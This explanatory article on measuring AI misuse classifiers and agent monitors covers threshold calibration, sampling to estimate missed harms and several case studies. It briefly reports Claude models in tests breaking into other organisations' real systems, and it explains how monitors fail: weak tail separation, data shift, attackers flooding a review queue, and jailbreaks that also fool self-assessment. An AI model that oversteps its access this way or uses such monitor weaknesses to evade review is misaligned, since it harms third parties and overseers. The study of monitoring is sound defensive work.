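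*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used split conformal calibration for monitors that warn when an AI agent's run is heading for failure, with a target of flagging at most 10% of successful runs. On one of the four benchmarks, all 18 trained versions of the main monitor exceeded that limit, with average rates between 10.8% and 13.1% depending on how far ahead the monitor had to warn. All 18 versions shared the same 718 successful calibration runs, so the result is closer to one unlucky sample than to 18 separate failures. The calibration guarantee holds only on average across samples, so the rate can exceed the limit for any one of them.

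Neither method promises that the classifier will detect anything. Both choose the threshold from harmless units alone, and a classifier that scored conversations at random would pass. They also assume that future harmless traffic resembles the calibration set, and they cover the overall rate, so one group of users can get far more than its share of false alarms. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14% of those that involved the workplace chat tool Slack. (The 14% was two cases out of 14.)

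### Four settings and three ways to fail

Gao's study applied the rank rule, at 95% confidence, in four settings. In each, he compared a monitor that used the visible text, a probe on the language model's internal activations, and a joint monitor that combined the two. The targets were:

- Models Under Pressure: whether a user's message concerns a high-stakes situation.
- LASR: whether a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, will refuse a request.
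- AgentDojo: whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out.
- ST-WebAgentBench: whether an agent working in customer-management software will fail its task.

He required 80% detection at both budgets, 5% and 10%, and fixed that requirement before looking at the results. No monitor met it:

| Setting and monitor | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detected, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detected, 10% budget |
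|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, probe on the last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, probe on the average over tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, joint | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

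An AgentDojo unit is a case that the agent attempted ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one attempt in which the agent ignored the planted instruction, and as a detection if it flagged at least one in which the agent obeyed, so the same case can count as both. The AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts, while the other AgentDojo figures are for cases.

ST-WebAgentBench failed for lack of calibration data. It had 23 harmless units, but the rule requires 29 for the looser budget and 59 for the tighter one. The software therefore set an infinite threshold and raised no alarms. This would look like a perfect score to someone who saw only the false-alarm rate, so Gao records it as an abstention. Split conformal calibration could have set a threshold for either budget from 23 units, though with a weaker guarantee. The monitor may still be good, since the test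 did not measure its detection.

LASR had plenty of calibration data and kept to both budgets, but it missed 28% of refusals at the 5% budget. The cause is poor separation in the tail, meaning that many of the cases the monitor should catch score no higher than the highest-scoring harmless ones. Dropping the safety margin from the activation probe's threshold raised its detection at the 5% budget only from 72% to 75%. Restricting the test to requests that did not appear in the official training set left the joint monitor at 71%. More calibration data would improve such a monitor's detection very little, because its scores need to separate the two kinds of case better.

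The AgentDojo probe that averaged over tokens is the extreme case. It had the highest AUROC of the AgentDojo monitors, yet it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at the 5% budget, and only four at 10%. Models Under Pressure is a mixed case. With only 69 calibration units, the rule had to set the threshold for the 5% budget at the highest calibration score, and the joint monitor had an actual false-alarm rate of 0.7%. A larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and caught some of the 36% that the monitor missed.

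Training the monitor on the part of the ROC curve within the false-alarm budget may improve poor separation. When Gao did this for false-alarm rates up to 10% on LASR, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is weak evidence, because he had already seen the test results, and a version trained for the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

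On AgentDojo, the last-token probe and the joint monitor exceeded the 10% budget because the data shifted between calibration and test. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. In 75 test cases, the probe raised 14 false alarms (18.7%) and the joint monitor raised 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred about once in 570 attempts. The shift may have occurred because the two sets came from different user tasks. Adding more of the same tasks to the calibration set would not have helped, because it would only have made the threshold more precise for the wrong traffic.

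The study is small. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, and AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench both tested a single agent model. The probe did help on Models Under Pressure, where adding it to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%.

### Scores that come in steps

The rank rule works best when nearly every unit has its own score, but many classifiers produce only a few distinct values. For example, the language model described earlier, which rates the service's conversations from 0 to 10, would raise 160 flags with a threshold of 9 and 360 with a threshold of 8, and no threshold would give a number in between.

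A developer can take the nearest step above the budget and overshoot it, as Srivastava and Paul's payment software did when many harmless sessions tied for the highest score. A developer who stays within the budget may end up with a classifier that never flags anything. This happened with some simpler monitors that Huang and colleagues built for comparison. Each monitor sorted an agent's progress into at most 8, 16, 32 or 64 states and gave each state one risk score. At the 10% budget, 25 of the 48 trained monitors flagged no test runs, including all 12 on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

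Huang and colleagues traced the cause in a related set of state-based monitors on the same benchmark. They had 136 successful runs for calibration, and the 10% budget allowed at most 12 of them to score above the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of those runs, depending on the monitor, reached the highest-risk state. Alerting on that state would exceed the budget, so the threshold had to be above the highest possible score, and the monitors could not raise any alerts. They still kept at least 90% of the ranking performance (area under the precision-recall curve) of the main monitor, whose highest scores on the same 136 runs were nearly all different.

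Finer scores usually solve the problem. On another benchmark, a setting that created more states cut the number of monitors that flagged nothing from 13 of 24 to 1 and barely changed their ranking performance. A service that uses a language model could ask it for a score out of 100, average several answers or break ties with a second classifier. It could also choose randomly among the tied conversations to fill the remaining review places, which keeps exactly to the budget.

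Rounding can make a threshold raise more alerts than intended. In an early version of the analysis, Huang and colleagues' software compared scores at too low a precision, so scores equal to the excluded value still raised alerts, which inflated both false alarms and detection. Plots can also mislead, because plotting software joins the available operating points with sloping lines, and those lines include points that no threshold produces. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, avoids this by reporting detection at the last point inside the budget that some threshold produces.

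### A fixed threshold or a fixed queue

With a frozen threshold, the number of flags varies with the traffic. The alternative is to fix the queue, so that reviewers read the 40 highest-scoring conversations each day and the threshold ends up wherever the fortieth score falls. In the earlier example of a week with a fraud campaign on Monday, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Flags, fixed threshold | Harmful conversations flagged | Flags, fixed queue | Harmful conversations found |
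|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 56 | 28 | 40 | 24 |
| Each other day | 36 | 8 | 40 | 9 |
| Whole week | 200 | 60 | 200 | 60 |

The fixed threshold gives reviewers 16 more flags than they can read on Monday and four fewer on each of the other days. If they carry the surplus over, they clear it by Friday but find four of the campaign's conversations late. The fixed queue never gives them more than they can read, but it drops those four conversations on Monday and fills the spare places later in the week with lower-scoring conversations, four of which happen to be harmful.

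The totals match only because this week averages 200 flags. If traffic doubled and stayed there, the fixed threshold would send 400 flags a week and the backlog would never clear. When Canale's simulated company network had ten times as many people and events, false alarms from simple signature rules rose from about 4,600 to 65,000 a day. Even in stable conditions, a threshold controls only the average. His frozen thresholds averaged 8.7 to 11.0 false alarms a day against a budget of ten, but most of the methods exceeded the budget in two to four of the seven test simulations.

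A fixed queue keeps reviewers from being overloaded, but harmful conversations may go unreviewed. An attacker could fill the queue with harmless conversations that look alarming and push the harmful ones below fortieth place. Ranking also has to wait for the day's scores, so software that judges each item as it arrives, for instance to halt an agent, has to use a threshold. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one such system, which looks for wrong answers in a language model's reasoning. Its developers used data the detector had not been trained on to find in advance the thresholds that would flag 10%, 20% or 40% of answers (0.90, 0.83 and 0.683), and stored them with the model.

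For the invented service, combining a strict frozen threshold with a daily ranking seems best. Conversations that score above the threshold could go to reviewers at once, however many there are that day, and the highest-scoring of the others could fill any of the day's 40 places that remain. Evaluations should then apply the same combination, because neither a frozen threshold nor a ranking alone would select the same conversations that reviewers see.

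### When to recalibrate

A classifier needs a new threshold after any change to it, such as a new prompt, a new version of the underlying model or a different rule for combining message scores. It also needs one for a new product or group of users, since their harmless conversations may score differently. Changes in ordinary traffic are harder to notice, because the usual quality measure can stay high while reviewers' workload rises.

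Canale shows this with a malware classifier that he trained on three months of real files and tested on the next eleven. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. If A's false-positive rate also became 6.2 times as high, the service would get about 870 false flags a week instead of 140. Canale recommends monitoring the alert rate at the threshold instead of the AUROC.

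Reviewers at the invented service read the flags and know which were false, so the service can track false flags as well as the total. If the total rises while the number of false flags stays steady, that suggests more harm. A rise in false flags suggests that the threshold no longer fits. If false flags were independent and averaged 140 a week, the weekly count would typically vary by about 12 either way, so a count above 175 would be good grounds to recalibrate. Flags from the same account tend to arrive together, which makes the count vary more, so the limit should be somewhat higher. A service with a fixed queue can't use the count, but it can track the score of the conversation ranked fortieth.

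A threshold that adjusts itself to keep the flag rate on target can hide a problem that grows slowly. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) tested this kind of threshold on simulated faults. A sudden fault of four standard deviations pushed the alarm rate up to 26% before the threshold adjusted. A gradual fault that grew to twice that size never pushed the rate above 14%, because the threshold rose along with it. A fraud campaign that grew by a few conversations a day could similarly raise the threshold enough to go unflagged. After each recalibration, the service should keep the old frozen threshold running in the background and have someone read a sample of the conversations that only the old one flags.

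Frequent recalibration also weakens the stated confidence, because a 95% guarantee covers only one threshold. A service that drew a new calibration set every week would expect two or three of its thresholds each year to exceed the limit, even if its traffic never changed.

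## Estimating how many harms were missed

Classifier A's sensitivity of 60% depends on the 40 harmful conversations it did not flag, which nobody at the invented service has read. Reviewers know only that 60 of the 200 flags were right. They would see the same flags if the unread traffic held 10 harmful conversations, which would make A's sensitivity 86%, or 1,000, which would make it 6%.

### Verification bias

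If reviewers read only flagged conversations, every harmful conversation they know about is one the classifier flagged. A naive calculation then gives a sensitivity of 60 out of 60, or 100%. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. A medical test looks more sensitive than it is when doctors order the definitive examination mainly for patients who tested positive.

Reading some unflagged conversations doesn't remove the bias unless the calculation also changes. Suppose reviewers read a random 4,990 of the 99,800 unflagged conversations, one in twenty, and find two harmful ones. Pooling everything they have read gives 60 out of 62, or 97%. But each of those two conversations stands for 20, so the classifier probably missed about 40, and its sensitivity is about 60%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the general form of this correction in 1983:

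$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flag})\,P(\text{flag})}{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flag})\,P(\text{flag}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no flag})\,P(\text{no flag})}.$$

The two harm rates come from reviewers' readings, and the shares of traffic with and without a flag come from the classifier's logs. Here the formula gives 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.0004), or 60%.

The correction works only if harmful unflagged conversations are as likely to be read as harmless ones. User complaints break that condition. If reviewers read 500 unflagged conversations that users had complained about and found 10 harmful, the formula would apply a 2% harm rate to all 99,800 unflagged conversations and put A's sensitivity at 3%. The service should treat conversations with complaints as a separate group, count the harmful ones directly, and sample the rest at random. The audit of Ash met the condition with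 its blind reading of 600 random conversations.

Automated pipelines have the same problem when one classifier checks another. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a design in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and a more accurate one checks only the flagged exchanges. The second classifier can show how many of those flags were unnecessary, but it never receives the harmful exchanges that the first one failed to flag. If the first classifier flagged 70% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 95% of those, the system would catch 66.5% overall, but testing the second classifier alone would give a figure of 95%.

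### A random sample that finds nothing

A random sample of 4,990 would take 25 weeks of the invented service's review budget. A sample of 1,000 takes five, but it gives strange results. Each of the 40 missed conversations has about a 1% chance of being in the sample, which leads to the following estimates:

| Harmful conversations in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity |
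|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 100 | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 200 | 23% |

The estimated number missed is right on average over many samples, but no single sample can give an answer near the true 60%. Two in three samples contain no harm, and the service might conclude from one of them that A misses nothing.

The rule of three shows how little that result proves. If a share $p$ of the unflagged conversations is harmful, a random sample of $n$ contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

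$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If reviewers read 1,000 of the 99,800 conversations and find no harms, the upper limit on the rate of missed harms is 0.3%. That allows up to 299 missed harms in total, so A's sensitivity could be as low as 60 out of 359, or 17%. To show that sensitivity is at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 4,990 conversations and find no harms. If the 99,800 conversations contained 40 harms, that would happen only 13% of the time.

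The service could instead spread the readings over a year. Reading 20 random unflagged conversations a week would use a tenth of the review budget and total 1,040 over the year. To make room, reviewers would skip the 20 lowest-scoring flags each week, and would miss at most about three harmful conversations a week as a result. The sample would give an estimate of the average for the year, but not for any particular week.

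### Reading more where harm is likely

Many missed harms probably score just below the threshold, so the service can divide the unflagged conversations into groups by score, called strata, and sample each group at its own rate. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 30 missed harms and the other 94,800 contain 10. Reviewers read 800 conversations from the first group and 200 from the second.

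Each conversation they read in the first group stands for 5,000/800, or 6.25, and each in the second stands for 94,800/200, or 474. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the harmful conversations that they find in the two samples, the estimated number missed is

$$\hat{M} = 6.25\,x_1 + 474\,x_2.$$

On average, reviewers will find 4.8 harms in the first sample and 0.02 in the second. A typical result is therefore five harms in the first and none in the second, which gives an estimate of 31 missed harms and a sensitivity of 66%. That is close to the truth, but finding no harms in 200 conversations is also consistent with a harm rate of about 1.5%, or 1,400 missed harms among the 94,800. Sensitivity could then be as low as 4%. If the second sample contained one harmful conversation, the estimate of missed harms would rise by 474 and sensitivity would appear to be about 11%.

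The 800/200 split finds far more harms than a random sample, yet it is slightly worse at estimating the total. The error is smallest when the number of readings in each group is proportional to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

where $N_h$ is the size of the group and $p_h$ is its harm rate. For these two groups, that means 284 readings near the threshold and 716 in the rest:

| How reviewers spend 1,000 readings | Harms they find on average | Typical error in the estimated number missed | Misses still possible in the lower group if they find none there |
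|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.4 | 63 | 300 |
| 800 near the threshold, 200 below | 4.8 | 70 | 1,400 |
| 284 near the threshold, 716 below | 1.8 | 43 | 400 |

The typical error is one standard deviation. It would be larger if missed harms tended to come from the same accounts. The service can't know the harm rates in advance, but it can start with a guess and adjust the split as results come in.

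The right split also depends on what the service wants to know. The 800 readings near the threshold give a fairly precise estimate of what a somewhat lower threshold would catch, and they supply examples for improving the classifier. They provide almost no information about harms that the classifier doesn't recognise, which may score near the bottom. Extrapolating from the readings near the threshold to low-scoring conversations assumes that the harm rate keeps falling with the score, and that assumption fails for new types of misuse.

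### Inverse-probability weights

Strata are a special case of a more general method, in which every unit can have its own chance of selection. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that unit $i$ enters the sample, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The estimated number of harms is then

$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A harmful conversation with a 1% chance of selection appears in about one sample out of 100 and counts as 100 when it does, so it contributes 1 to the estimate on average. The flagged conversations fit the same formula with a selection probability of 1, since reviewers read them all. Every conversation must have some chance of selection. If the service never samples conversations below a certain score, no weighting can account for the harms among them.

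With a further adjustment, the same sample can estimate how many distinct harms the classifier missed. A's 40 missed conversations include nine from schemes in which it flagged another conversation, so those nine should count as zero. Of the remaining 31, 21 are single-conversation harms, and 10 come from two harms of five conversations each. A harm with five unflagged conversations has five chances of entering the sample, so each of its conversations should count as a fifth. That gives 21 + 10 × 1/5, or 23, which matches the number of distinct harms that A missed. Reviewers would have to check the rest of an account whenever they found a harmful conversation in the sample, but they will find so few that this adds little work.

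### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses such weights every day. They define prevalence as the share of all views that went to content breaking a given policy. With $C_j$ for the number of views of item $j$ and $Y_j$ for whether it breaks the policy,

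$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

Each item counts once for every person who saw it, so an item that nobody saw doesn't count. A chat service would usually set every $C_j$ to 1.

The system draws each day's sample with probabilities proportional to

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. Setting $\gamma$ to zero makes the sample ignore the risk score, and setting $\nu$ to zero makes it ignore the views. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every item some extra weight regardless of its score. New items that have no score yet receive the day's median, so that they too can enter the sample.

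A language model that can read images labels each sampled item according to a written policy, and the team estimates prevalence by dividing each result by the item's selection probability. The team uses the risk scores only to select items for labeling. If the scores get worse, the margin of error should grow, but the estimate should not become biased. When the team changes its scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that both give the same prevalence estimate within the margin of error.

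Typical settings for three policy areas use 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day. Using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone. The system can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of an area's average prevalence. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so readers can't tell from these figures how rare a harm the system could track.

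Finding more violations doesn't automatically make the estimate more precise, because a few items with very large weights can dominate it. Dobi and colleagues therefore also report an effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted items would be as informative:

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of item $i$ in the total. For the invented service's 800/200 sample, this comes to about 220 out of 1,000. That is too gloomy for the purpose of counting misses, because the formula ignores how rarely the heavily weighted conversations are harmful, but it warns that most of the readings carry little of the weight.

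When harm is rare, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(prevalence / effective sample size). Estimating the invented service's prevalence of 0.1% to within 20% of its value requires an effective sample of about 96,000 conversations, nearly a week's traffic. That is far too many for human reviewers to read, and if a language model reads them instead, its mistakes will affect the estimate.

### When labelling errors outnumber the harms

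Suppose a language model reads all 99,800 unflagged conversations and labels 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. This produces 38 true positives and 499 false positives. Anyone who believed the labels would conclude that A had missed 537 harmful conversations and that its sensitivity was 10%.

A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can remove such errors from the total. If the labeller's sensitivity is $r$, its false-positive rate is $f$ and the measured harm rate is $\theta_L$, the true rate is

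$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}.$$

With the exact values of $r$ and $f$, this correction turns 537 back into 40. But $f$ has to be estimated from a test, and here the result depends almost entirely on that estimate. If the test put the false-positive rate at 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the corrected number of misses would be about 145. At 0.55%, it would be negative. Even a test on 10,000 conversations that people had confirmed were harmless would leave a margin of error of about 146 missed harms in either direction, several times the 40 that the service is trying to estimate.

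Pinterest tests its labeller on examples labelled by policy experts, and people check a random part of each day's sample. In relative terms, the labeller's accuracy on the expert-labelled examples was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 was within about 0.5%. Results that close are reassuring for common violations. For a rare violation, the absolute false-positive rate matters far more, and neither accuracy nor F1 measures it.

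The team usually leaves the correction out of its main figure and watches $r$ and $f$ over time instead. That is sensible for following trends in a common category, but in a rare one, false labels can also hide the trend. In the example above, if missed harms doubled from 40 to 80, the measured rate would rise by only 7%. Dobi and colleagues also say that changes in the mix of topics and in how the labeller interprets a policy often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does. They add that a larger sample alone won't fix a labelling problem.

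A better remedy for the invented service is to have people read the conversations that the model labels as harmful. Reading all 537 would take nearly three weeks of the review budget and find 38 real harms. Reviewers could instead read a random quarter of the conversations, about 134, which would contain nine or ten real harms, each counted as four in the estimate. The estimate would then leave out only the harms that the model missed.

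Human reviewers also mistake harmless conversations for harmful ones. If they did this with one harmless conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain on average one false positive and 0.4 real harms, and the average estimate of missed harms would rise from 40 to about 140. Few conversations in the sample will seem harmful, so the service can easily have a second person read each of those.

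### Planted cases and user reports

Because random reading is inefficient, companies often use substitutes. The simplest is to run the classifier on harmful examples written for the purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports such a test of a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, drew up a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier. It flagged 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms.

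The advantage of planted cases is that the denominator is known exactly. But they include only what the test's writers thought of. A classifier that learned from prompts written by the same people may do well on their test and badly on someone who phrases the question differently. The rule of three also applies to the absence of false alarms. If the test had included 300 harmless queries and the classifier had flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be 1%, the same as the loose classifier's.

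Planted cases are most useful for checking that the whole system works. If the service adds 20 invented fraud conversations to its live traffic and none reaches a reviewer, something is broken, whatever the true sensitivity is.

User reports come from real incidents and can reveal harms that no detector was built to find. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work.

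User reports give only a lower limit on the number of misses. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of harmful content at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They note that many harms go unreported and that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. Reports are likely to be even scarcer on a chatbot, where a person planning a fraud is often the only human who sees the conversation.

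### Overlap between detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, capture-recapture, can estimate a total number of harms from two detectors. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the harms that each detector finds, and let $m$ be the number that both find. If the detectors work independently, the second one should find the same share of the first one's harms as of all harms, so

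$$\frac{m}{n_1} = \frac{n_2}{H}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \hat{H} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose detector A finds 60 harmful conversations, detector B finds 40, and 24 of these were found by both. A found 24 of B's 40, so its estimated sensitivity is 60%. If A's 60 finds are 60% of all the harmful conversations, the estimated total is 100. Reviewers have to confirm that the flags are right, but they don't need to read any unflagged conversations.

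Independence is a lot to ask of two classifiers. Imagine that half of the 100 harmful conversations use explicit wording and half are subtle, and that the detectors are independent within each half:

| | Harmful conversations | Found by A | Found by the second detector | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 50 | 45 | 35 | 31.5 |
| Subtle | 50 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 | 33 |

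The formula now gives a total of 73 harms instead of 100, and A's sensitivity appears to be 82.5%, because both detectors find explicit cases easier and so agree more often than the formula assumes. Applying the formula to each half separately would give the right answer, 50 and 50, but this requires knowing which feature made some harms hard to detect. Karne's finding that seven monitors all did worse on requests that models would answer suggests that such shared weaknesses are common. The estimate also leaves out any harm that neither detector could ever find.

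The opposite problem arises when each detector handles different cases. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material that it had found by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. It made another 2,018 reports based on a classifier that looks for new material. By definition, the second group covers images that hash matching had not identified, so the two groups have no overlap and the formula would divide by zero. We can use the counts to compare how much each method contributed, but not to estimate how much both missed.

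Two language-model classifiers are a poor pair for this method. Pairing a classifier with evidence from outside the text, such as banks' complaints about fraudulent payments, would be better. Even then, if the two sources probably tend to catch the same harms, as is usual, the service should treat the resulting sensitivity as an upper limit.

### A stronger classifier as the reference

Another substitute is to treat the verdicts of a more capable, more expensive classifier as correct. This measures relative sensitivity, the share of conversations flagged by the expensive classifier that the cheaper one also flags.

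*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports figures of this kind for a system at Anthropic. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently people should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The method takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and keeps the results in memory, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few words.

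On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. Business Today adds that users don't see the assessments and that the system doesn't block anything. The system has run since June 2026 and covers a large part of Claude's traffic.

Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the reference classifier flagged, but the share of true harms it flagged could be higher or lower, for two reasons. First, some of the reference classifier's flags may be wrong. If half of them were, self-assessment might flag 95% of the truly harmful conversations in that set and 61% of the harmless ones, or the reverse, and the average would be 78% either way. Second, the reference classifier may have missed some real harms. If it flagged 70 of the invented service's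 100 harmful conversations, and self-assessment flagged 95% of those 70, the true sensitivity of self-assessment could be anywhere from 67% to 97%, depending on how many of the other 30 it flagged.

It would probably lie near the lower end, because the two methods are likely to share blind spots. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around its safeguards. A trick that gets the model to answer a request may also lead it to rate the request as harmless.

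Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. Relative sensitivity doesn't count such discoveries. If the reference classifier's verdicts also determine what counts as a false positive, a real harm that only self-assessment flagged would be counted as a false positive.

The false-positive rate also limits the use of these figures, because 1% is the loose classifier's rate and would send the invented service's reviewers more conversations than they could read. Reviewers could use the priority scores to choose 200 conversations, but neither the 78% nor the 94% would apply to that shorter list. The 94% for high-priority cases is more relevant, but it doesn't show what share of truly serious harms the reference classifier rates as high priority.

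People can improve a comparison of two classifiers by reading a random sample from each of three groups: conversations that both flagged, conversations that only one flagged and conversations that neither flagged. If they read only the disagreements, which are few and interesting, they will miss the mistakes that both classifiers make.

### Two searches through Anthropic's transcripts

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The system recorded no flags in that period, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors had written.

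The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from attempts to provoke harmful answers, known as red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 in full, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

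The 30 random transcripts were a worthwhile check on one of the exclusions. According to a footnote in the report, before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of Anthropic's vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough to get access. None of the 30 transcripts showed misuse, but the full group of 378 could still contain about 34 bad ones.

The Next Web's account mentions no sample of the exchanges that Sonnet 5 did not flag. As described there, the review measures how many of the flags were real concerns, but doesn't estimate how many harmful exchanges the model missed. A small random sample wouldn't have helped much, because even if 1,000 random exchanges contained no harmful ones, there could still be up to about 400,000 among 133 million.

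The red-teaming exercises could have provided a better test, because they produced attempts that Anthropic's staff knew to be harmful in form. The share of biological red-teaming transcripts that the model flagged would have roughly estimated its sensitivity, but The Next Web gives only the number flagged, 378, and not the total. Anthropic also relied partly on other evidence, such as how short most of the conversations were, to conclude that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

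A second case shows how a search can miss harm before any classifier has scored it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The software search that collected those transcripts had missed another set with internet access. Staff noticed the omission while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

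Reading more random transcripts from the 141,000 could not have revealed that miss. The fourth incident had a selection probability of zero, so inverse-probability weights would not have helped either. The completeness of the sampling list is therefore the first thing to check when estimating missed harms.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Recovering known cases is a useful test, but four is a small number. A search that had only a 47% chance of finding each such incident would still find all four about one time in twenty. The team also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than incidents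 it didn't know about.

### What EU law requires companies to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediary services to publish reports on their content moderation at least once a year, though most small companies are exempt. Under Article 15, a company that moderates content automatically must describe the system and its purpose, give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and list any safeguards. Under Article 42, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

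Whether this covers an AI chatbot depends on the feature. In a document about its report, Anthropic treats only some features of Claude.ai as covered by the Act.

Article 15 does not prescribe a formula for accuracy or require a sample of content that the system left alone. The invented service could report A's accuracy of 99.82%, which would provide almost no information about missed harms. It could also report how often it reversed a decision after a complaint. If it closed 60 accounts and reopened three, the error rate would be 5%, but that rate would cover only people who had complained, and people whose fraud was missed would have no reason to complain. To help regulators estimate the misses, a company would also have to report how many unflagged conversations its reviewers had read, how it chose them and how many were harmful.

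## Margins of error when cases are clustered

Classifier A flagged 60 of the invented service's 100 harmful conversations. In another week, it might have caught 50% or 70%. A margin of error shows how much such a figure would typically vary, but developers often leave it out. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes an informal search for psychology articles that gave precision and recall or F1 for language models. Fewer than half of the articles it found reported any measure of uncertainty.

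The textbook calculation starts from the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{100}} = 0.049,$$

or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from 50% to 70%. That is far too narrow for A, because 25 of the 100 conversations come from one campaign and A flagged all of them.

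If reviewers had found every harmful conversation, 60% would be exactly right for that week. The margin of error applies to A's performance on harms in other weeks, assuming they arise in the same way. If the service only estimated the number of misses from a sample, that estimate adds further uncertainty.

### What makes cases alike

A cluster is a group of cases likely to share an outcome. A service that monitors AI conversations has at least five sources of them:

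- **One account.** A user who returns to the same plan tends to use the same words, so a classifier that flags the first conversation will probably flag the rest.
- **One copied prompt.** Strangers paste the same template, as in the study of how users mistreat chatbots.
- **One agent's run.** Each call to the model repeats much of the text of earlier calls, so a monitor scores nearly the same input many times.
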